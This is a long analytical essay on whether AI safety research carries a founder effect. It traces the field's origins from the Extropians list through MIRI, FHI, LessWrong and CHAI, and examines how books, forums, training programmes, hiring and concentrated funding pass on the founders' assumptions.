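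Stars probably didn't keep outsiders away by controlling money and journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels and only three edited journals. Their fame alone seems to have deterred outsiders, whose papers rose by 13% after the death of a star in the more cited half and by 4% after the death of one in the less cited half. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders would rather work on something else than challenge a leading figure.

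The star's associates may go on discouraging outsiders. Among the more cited stars, outsiders' papers increased by these amounts after the death:

| Feature of the subfield before the death | Below the median | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| How similar its papers were to one another | +22% | +7% |
| How often its authors worked in closed circles | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials written by the star's co-authors (a sign of influence at journals) | +16% | +9% |
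| Star's co-authors on grant panels | +14% | −8% |

All four rows show differences in the same direction, but the evidence is much weaker than for the main result. The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. The 8% fall comes from a small group of subfields, and the true change could easily be zero. Subfields with well-placed co-authors may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to gatekeeping.

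The main result concerns the influence of a powerful person who is still present. If outsiders come in once that person has gone, the pattern looks more like founder's syndrome than a founder effect. The rows about co-authors are more relevant to inheritance. They suggest a close-knit group can go on protecting a leader's approach after the leader has gone, much as established kelp can keep newcomers off a stretch of rock.

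The new papers dealt with the subfield's central questions but drew on other literature, and the growth came entirely from papers that cited nothing within the subfield. The study's design partly guaranteed that a leader's choice of problems would appear to last longer than the leader's methods, because the software counted a paper as part of the subfield only if its subject resembled the star's. Outsiders who abandoned those questions for better ones would not appear in the data.

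Azoulay and colleagues don't conclude that stars hold science back. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In a young field, keeping outsiders at a distance may help, because people who share assumptions can build on one another's results. The findings also may not apply outside the life sciences, where most researchers belong to small clusters around a few laboratories. Early AI safety research was similarly clustered, but many of its authors worked alone, and Azoulay and colleagues expect outsiders to meet less resistance in fields where many people work alone.

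### How inheriting ideas differs from inheriting genes

Animals get their genes from their parents, but people also learn from peers and from older people who are not their parents, which *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* calls horizontal and oblique transmission. This can weaken a founder effect, because a good idea can spread through a whole group within months rather than over a generation. It can also strengthen one if everybody learns from the same person, since one writer can reach everyone in a small field, a larger share than any one animal could parent in a large population.

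The number of founder equivalents is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so it falls when contributions are unequal. If one writer supplies 60% of a group's ideas and eight others supply 5% each, the sum is 0.36 + 8 × 0.0025 = 0.38, and the nine writers are equivalent to about 2.6 who contribute equally.

People can also drop an idea or reinvent one, and on the whole this weakens founder effects. A population can gain a gene variant its founders lacked only through migration or a rare mutation, whereas anybody who works on the same problem can think of an idea the founders lacked. The participants in the dark room returned to four inches without meeting any outsiders, because each could see the light. Reinvention is less likely when an idea requires years of training that nobody in the group has had, and people have less reason to drop a belief if nothing contradicts it.

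Ideas change as people copy them, often towards what people already believe. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment in which a story passed from person to person along a chain. People early in the chain reproduced the details that contradicted gender stereotypes, but stereotypical details survived better further along. This too weakens founder effects, since a founder's unusual view becomes more ordinary with each retelling.

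A group can even acquire traditions that its founders never had. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports experiments in which the first person in each chain read a story about an invented island, for example one where purple berries were poisonous to one kind of creature. The story mentioned only the danger, but new norms appeared as people passed it along the chains. A visitor who found everyone at the end of a chain following the same rule might reasonably but wrongly attribute it to the founder.

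Ideas can arrive from outside without anybody joining. A Texas puma had to travel to Florida to pass on its genes, whereas a researcher can pick up an economist's model by reading a paper. This is a strong reason to expect founder effects to be weaker in ideas than in genes, especially when the parent population is still publishing. But people may not use the ideas available to them. MacNeil cites two anthropological studies of Native American soldiers who came home from the Second World War with new ideas. A close-knit Zuni village rejected the ideas and forced persistent innovators to leave, while the more loosely organised Navajo gave their veterans some prestige and eagerly took up farm machinery. The two peoples differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the finding that outsiders contribute less to tightly connected subfields.

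Unlike animals, which can't change their genes, founders can change their minds, and this weakens their effect. Newcomers can also adopt the founders' views when they join, which strengthens the effect and makes growth a poor remedy. If newcomers make up a share m of each generation and a share c of them convert on arrival, the difference from the parent population is multiplied each generation by 1−m(1−c), instead of the 1−m that applies to genes. In a field that doubles every generation, half the members are new, so without conversion the difference halves in one generation. If 80% of newcomers convert, halving it takes between six and seven generations.

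That calculation assumes that newcomers really change their minds. Some will already have agreed with the founders before they joined. The numbers would be the same, but self-selection rather than persuasion would be keeping the founders' views common. Others may only say what the group expects, and could stop as soon as it became safe to disagree.

People may also prefer whatever most others believe. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who did much to develop the mathematical theory of cultural evolution, called this conformist transmission. People are more likely to adopt a common view than they would be if they each copied someone at random, an effect with no counterpart in genetic drift. Suppose that each new member asks three people chosen at random and takes the view that at least two of them hold. If a view's present share is p, its share among new members will be 3p²−2p³. A view held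 by 70% of the founders rises to 78%, 88% and then 96% over three generations, while one held by 5% falls to 0.7% in a single generation.

This strengthens founder effects for views that most founders shared and weakens them for views that only a few held. It also helps the majority view survive when newcomers arrive. In a simple example, everyone in a group begins with the founders' view, and in every generation outsiders with a different view replace 10% of the group before the new members ask others for their views. If people copied at random, only 12% would still hold the founders' view after 20 generations. If they adopted the majority view among three people, the share holding the founders' view would settle at about 93%.

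Real people don't follow this rule so mechanically, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how strongly they favour the majority. Even under the rule, the founders' view lasts indefinitely only if outsiders replace no more than one-ninth of the group in each generation. If they replace slightly more, the view declines slowly at first and then collapses.

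## Who founded AI safety research, and from what larger population did they come?

AI safety research grew out of a series of small groups whose members overlapped. The oldest was the Extropians, who argued about where technology was heading on a mailing list in the 1990s. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names some well-known members, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* adds Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

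It is unclear how many people belonged to the Extropians list, and a headcount would overstate its variety if a few members wrote most of the messages. In June 1994, Wilson (1994) joked in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* that the list had gone quiet since one member left, which hints that a few did.

The members were discussing superhuman AI long before anyone paid them to. In a September 1998 debate, Finney (1998) suggested that people might predict a few simple things about machines far more intelligent than themselves, much as ants can predict some of what humans do. Hanson and Bostrom also took part, seven years before Bostrom had an institute.

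### From a mailing list to an institute

Yudkowsky, then still a teenager, wanted to do more than discuss the subject. In April 1999, he announced a new mailing list for people who hoped to bring about the singularity, the point at which machines smarter than humans take over the development of technology (Yudkowsky, 1999, *LIST*). He called the Extropians list "the original parent" of the new one. That September, he asked who had founded the Extropians' institute and a similar one for nanotechnology, how large the first group was and where the early money came from (Yudkowsky, 1999, *History of ExI and Foresight?*).

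A third such institute followed less than a year later. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky was 20 and had no degree. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

In 2001 Yudkowsky also started a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four". The name refers to the top level of a scale of how strange a future people can contemplate without alarm, and he openly sought people at that level for the list.

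It is hard to say when this work became safety research. The institute's first aim was to speed up AI, and Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places its shift to AI risk in 2005. But Yudkowsky had begun to change course by 2001, when he wrote a long technical proposal on how to make an AI benevolent. Some of the first people to work on AI safety were therefore enthusiasts who had come together to speed up AI and later became worried about it.

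### Oxford, the blogs and the money

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director in the early years, and they worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, for which they had a European grant. AI became a main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

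People who knew each other from the Extropians list met again at FHI. LittleSis' *Nick Bostrom has/had a position (Founder) at Future of Humanity Institute* lists both Hanson and Drexler among FHI's staff and associates. In November 2006, FHI helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future, and Hanson and Yudkowsky became its main writers. Yudkowsky's posts and their readers moved to a new forum, LessWrong, in 2009.

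Effective altruism became connected to these groups through people who already belonged to them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and FHI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, took longer to persuade. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how he declined to recommend a grant to the Singularity Institute in 2011. He admitted to knowing little about AI, so he looked at what better-informed people did, and few of them endorsed the institute.

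Karnofsky changed his mind after *Superintelligence* and an open letter on AI research from the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with existential risk. He concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, was the home of expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the area in 2015.

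Even so, most of the money went to organisations other than MIRI. In 2016 MIRI received $500,000, while the new Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, received about $5.5 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. MIRI's three founders had started first, but other people founded the organisations that grew fastest after 2016.

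### Who the founders were

There were probably no more than a few dozen paid AI risk researchers before 2014. No one kept a register of the people who worked on AI risk then, so the surviving evidence is staff lists, archived emails and surveys of LessWrong's readers.

The people on the staff lists had backgrounds in philosophy, mathematics and computing, among other fields. Bostrom and Ord were philosophers, Armstrong was a mathematician and Dewey had studied computer science. Anders Sandberg of FHI had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, Legg had one in machine learning, and Hanson was a professor of economics. Nearly all of them worked in Britain or the United States, and Sabine Atkins is the only woman named so far. Several had no formal training in the subject they became known for. One interviewee told Taillandier and colleagues that "everybody is self-taught" among the main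 advocates of effective altruism's causes, including Yudkowsky.

The blogger Scott Alexander began surveying LessWrong's readers in 2009. *Survey Results* covers 166 people, of whom 160 were men and five were women. Their median age was 25, and 94% of those who gave their race were white. Women earned about 18% of American bachelor's degrees in computer science at the time, so 165 randomly chosen computer science graduates would have included about 30 women. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap, so something about the forum, the subject or the way women heard of them must have made women less likely to join or to answer.

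*2012 Survey Results* (2012) is more useful because the survey reached nearly 1,200 people and asked about their work. Of these, 55% lived in the United States and another 20% in Britain, Canada or Australia. About 89% were men, the median age was 26, 41% were students and 6% had a PhD.

| Field of work or study | Share of respondents, 2012 |
|---|---|
| Practical computing | 29% |
| Mathematics | 9% |
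| Engineering | 8% |
| Academic computing | 6% |
| Physics | 6% |
| Finance and economics | 5.5% |
| AI | 3% |
| Philosophy | 3% |
| Psychology | 2% |
| Other social sciences | 2% |
| Law | 2% |

The survey's respondents were mostly not the founders. Nearly half had never posted on the site. At least three-quarters had given nothing to the Singularity Institute or its sister charity that year, and only 13.5% picked AI as the likeliest cause of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2100. More chose an engineered pandemic or environmental collapse. The survey also missed some people at the centre of the community, including friends of Alexander's who hadn't heard of it. It is better evidence about the pool from which the early organisations could recruit than about the founders.

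That pool was already much less varied than the wider world, and recruiting a small staff from it could easily reduce the variety further. If an organisation had picked 20 of the 2012 respondents at random, the chance of getting nobody from law would have been about 70%, and nobody from AI about 51%. Employers don't hire at random, but the calculation shows that a small field could easily, by chance, begin without anyone from a profession that was already rare in the pool.

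### What the larger population knew

What the founders lacked depends on the population they are compared with. If that population is everyone who already worried about superhuman AI in the 1990s, the founders may have been a large part of it and lacked little. The founder-effect claim requires comparing them with a wider group, everyone whose training could have helped to make powerful machines safe. Most of those people had never heard of the Extropians, but some had worked on closely related problems.

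Researchers in machine learning had already seen programs earn rewards in ways nobody wanted. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. It learned to ride in small circles, because it gained reward on the way towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), and pays the program the following bonus for moving from s to a new situation s′:

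bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the factor by which the program discounts a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the bonuses around any circle add up to zero, because every gain in score is cancelled by an equal loss on the way back. The three proved that such bonuses never change which behaviour is best. Their proof, which concerned a machine that does what its designers reward instead of what they want, appeared in the same year as Yudkowsky's list for singularitarians.

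Safety engineers knew a good deal about how complicated machines hurt people. In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a study of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses. Programming errors set off the accidents, but the manufacturer had also removed the hardware locks that protected patients in earlier models and was slow to believe reports of injuries. Leveson later argued that safety is a property of the whole system, including the organisation that runs it, and that engineers can't ensure it by making each part reliable. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, was more pessimistic. He had concluded in 1984 that serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in.

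Scholars of science and technology studies, who examine how scientists and engineers work in practice, had looked at how organisations persuade themselves to take risks. Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger* traced how NASA engineers and managers saw damage to the rocket's seals on flight after flight, and each time judged a little more of it acceptable.

Economists had a theory of what goes wrong when one party acts on behalf of another. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for the part of a job that is easy to measure draws their effort away from the rest. In 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether the law could let an AI serve as a trustee and manage property for someone else.

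The field closest to early AI safety research was machine ethics, whose researchers were trying to give machines the ability to make moral decisions. They held a symposium in 2005, the year FHI opened, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published the field's best-known book, *Moral Machines*, in 2009. The machine ethicists' question overlapped with Yudkowsky's, but they were mostly thinking of machines that people might build soon.

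None of this work addressed quite the same problem as the founders did. The Therac-25 didn't try to get around its safety locks, and an employee who games a bonus scheme is no cleverer than the employer. Specialists in these fields might therefore have contributed less than their achievements suggest, but they had studied real failures, which hardly anyone in the founding groups had done.

Many of the lawyers and social scientists who took an interest in AI in the 2010s went into the neighbouring field of AI ethics rather than AI safety. Justen dates the rise of AI ethics to the middle of the decade, when researchers were documenting bias in facial recognition and in software used in criminal sentencing. The first workshop on fairness in machine learning took place in 2014, just as AI safety was beginning to attract academics.

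### How far academics kept the founders out

The founders of AI safety lived among universities and could have walked into a computer science department, so they were not physically isolated like birds on a remote island. They might not have been warmly welcomed, though. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared academics' suspicion to what one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

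These are two people's recollections, but evidence from the time supports them. In 2008 and 2009 the main American association of AI researchers had a panel of its members consider the long-term risks. Most were sceptical of runaway self-improvement and of humans losing control on a large scale, though they recommended more research on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems. Several years later, a computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that working on AI safety would mean losing grants and supporting fewer students, but that "a better person" might do it anyway.

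Even at Oxford, FHI depended on the approval of people who did not share its interests. Sandberg recalls that outside faculty sat on its appointment panels and researchers took on less relevant projects for the funding. FHI members later began publishing at AI conferences, partly because AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety.

Dismissal affects who joins as well as how many. In the earlier example, self-selection alone raised a view's share from 5% to about 34%. Suppose ridicule also puts off four out of five people who don't hold the view and none of those who do. The holders are then 50 times as likely to join, instead of ten, and their share rises to about 72%. This makes the group look stranger to outsiders, which may bring more ridicule.

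The founders also kept to themselves by choice. Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, and one of the three common answers was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Another was that they didn't know how to write such papers. This was in 2023, when the subject was becoming respectable, so academics' dismissal of the field can't fully explain this isolation. Krueger also blamed LessWrong for some of the academics' contempt, because people there had confidently endorsed claims that established researchers thought unsupported.

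The two causes are hard to separate because each made the other worse. But the academics' part matters for the founder-effect claim. If established researchers refused to work on the subject, the founders didn't exclude them, and the early field was narrow partly because of what universities would tolerate.

The response to the first large offer of money suggests that a lack of prestige and funding had held many people back. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, using a donation from Elon Musk, invited proposals for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 received grants. Wallach, the machine ethicist, was among the recipients. Some applicants no doubt relabelled work they were already doing, but few can have been too embarrassed to be associated with the subject.

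### One founding or several?

The people who entered from machine learning between about 2014 and 2016 might count as a second set of founders. Russell, who started CHAI in 2016, had co-written the standard textbook on AI, whose first edition, in 1995, discussed what would happen if the field succeeded. CHAI's central method also came from machine learning. Around 2000, Russell and Ng had worked out how a program could infer what someone wants from their behaviour. In June 2016 six researchers, three of them at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described the subject with examples that any machine learning researcher would recognise, such as cleaning robots that knock over vases.

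Yet there were personal links to the earlier groups almost everywhere.

| Group | Began | Size at the start | Links to earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians list | Early 1990s | Unknown | None in this field |
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | 3 founders | Yudkowsky |
| FHI | 2005 | 4, with its director | Bostrom, Hanson |
| LessWrong | 2009 | 166 answered the first survey | Yudkowsky, readers of Overcoming Bias |
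| DeepMind's safety team | About 2016 | A handful | Legg |
| OpenAI's safety team | 2016 | A handful | Paul Christiano, a frequent writer on LessWrong |
| CHAI | 2016 | About 8 professors | Russell had spoken at an FHI conference in 2013 |

DeepMind had the oldest connection. According to Justen, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, to the investor Peter Thiel at a party in 2010, and Thiel gave them their first major investment within weeks. Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI the following January.

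The links to OpenAI were closer still. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant, it disclosed that OpenAI researchers Christiano and Dario Amodei were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Both men had also helped write *Concrete Problems*. These ties make it hard to call the two groups of founders independent.

CHAI has the best claim to a separate origin, because Russell had raised the question before the Singularity Institute existed and most of the other professors had made their careers in academic AI. But Russell had read the earlier group's work, and the 2009 edition of his textbook discusses Yudkowsky's.

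AI safety research may have mixed origins. Much of its technical method after 2016 came from machine learning. But Bostrom, Yudkowsky and people who had read them were the main source of the newcomers' belief that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and of their habit of treating this as a problem for researchers to solve. The field therefore tends to look as if it had two foundings if we trace its methods, but something closer to one if we trace its choice of problem.

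The researchers who came from machine learning brought little expertise from the other missing disciplines. CHAI's first professors were all computer scientists except for one cognitive scientist. The first sizeable group from the social sciences formed in 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI to set up an AI governance programme. The programme eventually became the institute's largest team.

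## How do the founders' assumptions reach newcomers?

Most people now in AI safety joined after 2016, so the founders' assumptions could have lasted only if newcomers adopted them or already held them. A typical newcomer reads a few well-known books and forum posts, takes an introductory course, gets career advice, perhaps joins a training programme, and then looks for a job or a grant. Some people come to share the field's assumptions during this process. Others leave because they find the assumptions implausible, or are turned down for programmes, jobs or grants. Both processes would make the people who stay agree with existing members more than outsiders do.

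### A study of how the field sustains itself

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) described many of these channels in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, the team studied four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. The team argues that these activities reinforce one another, and that members spread the community's ideas by taking jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

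Ahmed explained the method in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink. To find out who worked on AI safety, the team began with the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed this grant-maker in 2022, before his company went bankrupt later that year. The team then observed the forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. In a companion study, they asked people what working on alignment involved. Ahmed found most interviewees earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists.

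Because the study begins with grants from Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, it will turn up many links to effective altruism and may miss a researcher who has a government grant and publishes at ordinary conferences. Economists, too, have standard textbooks, hire one another's students and compete for grants from a few funders, and without a comparison group the study can't show whether AI safety researchers depend on these things more.

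Researchers also can't separate teaching from selection just by watching a community. If the members of a forum agree, they may have persuaded one another, or people who disagreed may have left before the researchers arrived. To find out, researchers would need to know what people believed before they joined and what happened to those who left. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study for the community's reliance on trust and reputation and for the risk of an intellectual monoculture, a risk that observation can suggest but can't measure.

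The article itself came out of a fairly closed process. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jenna Burrell, who co-edited that issue of the journal, says the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Many of the papers had been hard to publish, and her co-editor said earlier reviewers had found some of them too negative or too general about people. This doesn't make Ahmed and colleagues' observations wrong, and people inside the field report some of the same things.

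### Books and courses

According to Ahmed, newcomers tended to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and the books of William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Bostrom and Ord both worked at FHI, so their readers get the founders' arguments first-hand. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including the Harry Potter story, led them to join the field.

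It is hard to tell how many readers such books persuade and how many already agreed. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, included in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, those who had thought more about machines as capable as people were more likely to see a serious risk of catastrophe and to want more safety research. The arguments may have convinced them, or people who were already worried may have thought more about the subject. Most of what they could read on it may also have come from worried authors.

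The same analysis covers 61 people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals, a popular introductory course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship next, and only two planned to seek funding. Most would therefore soon face a second round of selection, this time by employers.

Recruiters have also tested which texts persuade outsiders. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* describes a 2022 test in which about 28 machine learning researchers assessed each of several short pieces. A course organiser who followed such ratings might replace the founders' style of argument with one more familiar to machine learning researchers. The founders' conclusions could then spread more easily because the new texts would be more persuasive.

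### Forums and papers

Anyone can join LessWrong, but its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only people whom existing members trust. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, and suggest that applicants earn trust by posting a lot of great alignment content on LessWrong. A well-published professor might therefore have to win over LessWrong's readers first. LessWrong also gives more weight to the votes of users whose own posts have received many votes, so newcomers have less say over which posts become prominent.

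These rules restrict who can write on the Alignment Forum, but anyone can read it. The larger obstacle may be that outsiders don't read it and its authors often publish nowhere else. *Publish or perish*, Krueger's 2023 post on LessWrong, lists three reasons that researchers gave him for avoiding academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy with other things and nobody wanted to write the papers.

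Krueger calls the post a "stylized recounting of a few conversations", so it shows that people gave these reasons but not how common they were. Krueger himself suggested, cynically, that avoiding publication protects researchers from competition, because others have to come to them and more skilled people are less likely to show that their work is wrong. Commenters replied that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and that researchers who don't publish formally lose credit for their ideas. Krueger answered that he was describing incentives and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

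One commenter who works on both alignment and neuroscience thought that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had put the same effort into journal papers. Another had shown forum articles to machine learning researchers, who either assumed that an unfamiliar author must be unknown for good reason or couldn't judge the work because it had too little code and mathematics. Peer review would expose forum authors to readers who don't share their assumptions. Without it, authors have to seek out such readers themselves, as the first commenter did. Others in the discussion called him unusually energetic about it.

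### Career advice, training and jobs

The best-known source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, an organisation that grew out of effective altruism. According to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, it has reached more than ten million readers, reports over 3,000 significant changes of career plan and gets about 80% of its funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its advisers rank problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. People who accept that test and count future generations heavily are likely to put AI risk near the top, while others may never take the advice.

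Career advice can also pass on the founders' idea of what a useful person does. *AI safety undervalues founders*, which uses "founders" for people who start organisations, argues that 80,000 Hours features researchers far more often than organisation builders. The essay traces this preference to the academics and individual technology workers who began effective altruism and the rationalist community. This claim of a founder effect comes from inside the field, but a shortage of research could equally explain why advisers asked for researchers. Funders can counter such a preference. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, open in 2026, calls for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

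Some recruiters openly look for people like themselves. *Now what?* describes, with some irony, a newcomer who reasons that recruiting "two other people like me" will double their impact. "Like me" presumably means equally committed, but recruiters can most easily find such people among their friends and classmates. Homophily is the sociological term for this tendency to associate with people of one's own group.

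Training programmes choose newcomers more formally. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme matches early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that admission is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. According to Longterm Wiki, the programme has more than 100 scholars a year, and 78% of its alumni work on alignment.

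As AI safety becomes more popular and competition for places grows, mentors have more room to select newcomers for their opinions as well as their ability. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 50 places, that 200 are good enough, and that 30% of those 200 share the mentors' view of AI risk. The mentors could then fill every place with able people who agree with them. If only 50 applicants were good enough, and 30% of them agreed, the mentors would have to accept 35 who disagreed to fill every place. These numbers are invented, and mentors may well prefer someone who argues with them.

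Hiring depends heavily on who people already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than assessing a stranger. Employers are also closely connected, as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, illustrates. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from 80,000 Hours and from the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. It began as a project of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

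Such ties mean that someone who has passed one filter is likely to know the people who run the next one. They don't prove that METR's staff agree with one another, or that outsiders would have done the work better.

### Prizes and forecasts

Ahmed and colleagues count prizes among the practices that hold the community together, but prizes can also reward dissent. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. After the fund closed, Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest with $225,000 in prizes. Most of the six winning essays in 2023 argued that advanced AI was less dangerous or further off. One took low interest rates as a sign that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, and another put the chance of a certain kind of deceptive AI below 1%.

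The contest limited which problems competitors could address more than which conclusions they could reach. The judges were evidently willing to award prizes to answers that differed from their own. But the funder chose the questions, so a competitor who thought biased hiring software mattered more than the arrival date of superhuman AI could not enter work on that subject.

In forecasting, similarly, people with a particular view of what matters choose the questions, even though anyone may be able to answer them. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* judges forecasts by how much they affect important decisions, mostly those important "from an EA perspective". Its examples include which causes 80,000 Hours should recommend and whether alignment researchers should expect AI to improve quickly or slowly once it reaches human level.

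Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, which gives them a protection that most of the other channels lack. In the experiment with the planted 15-inch estimate, newcomers corrected the group because each could see the light for themselves. Forecasters can correct one another in the same way about next year's events, but much less so about whether AI will cause a catastrophe decades from now.

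### Grants

American government agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who already worry about advanced AI. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to a Transformer article that appears to date from late 2025. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

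The sums have grown sharply since. Coefficient's staff expect about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The organisation directed a similar amount, just over $1 billion, to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The $1 billion for AI may not cover the same kinds of grant as the earlier $205 million, so the increase is approximate. Coefficient's exact share of the field's money is also unknown, because it doesn't publish every grant.

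Adding donors may not add much independent judgement. Coefficient's staff also advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give. The largest fortunes also depend on the AI industry. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) names the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies as major sources of money, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Tallinn gave money to MIRI in its early years and Moskovitz has funded Open Philanthropy's AI work since 2015, so two of the founding cohort's funders still influence who gets funded. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, is funded by a $36 million Coefficient grant and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

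A funder this large can make a topic popular. One possible example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside AI models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes that enthusiasm to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and grant-makers associated with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a milder version of the point in a 2024 paper, noting that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. Researchers also had scientific reasons to find the topic attractive, and these remarks don't show how much the money mattered.

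Concentrated funding preserves the funders' current priorities, which may differ from the founders'. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do or tend to do. The Singularity Institute did little work of that kind because there were no such models to test. A dominant funder can therefore move a field away from its founders' methods more quickly than many small funders could.

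Grants can also bring in people who don't share the funder's outlook. Ahmed noticed that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and saw it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". Ahmed worries that they don't ask what ideas lie behind the money, and says that some forum users advised one another to play down links to effective altruism. But a professor who takes the money and keeps their own views is some evidence against a founder effect, because the usual channels did not filter them out.

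### The case for recruiting this way

Defenders of the field's habits first argue that formal publication is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also works badly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have ChatGPT do their reviews that one leading conference published a statement condemning the practice.

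They also need to trust one another. Researchers share unfinished results more readily with people they know, and a safety organisation takes a risk when it hires people who don't share its aims. In 2025 three people from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, started a company to provide training data that would help AI replace human workers. Some effective altruists saw this as a reason to check recruits' values more carefully.

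AI safety was an unfashionable subject that few people worked on for about a decade, so those who did got to know one another and had hardly anyone else to hire. This explains how their network formed better than it explains why it should stay closed now that programmes turn away most of their applicants.

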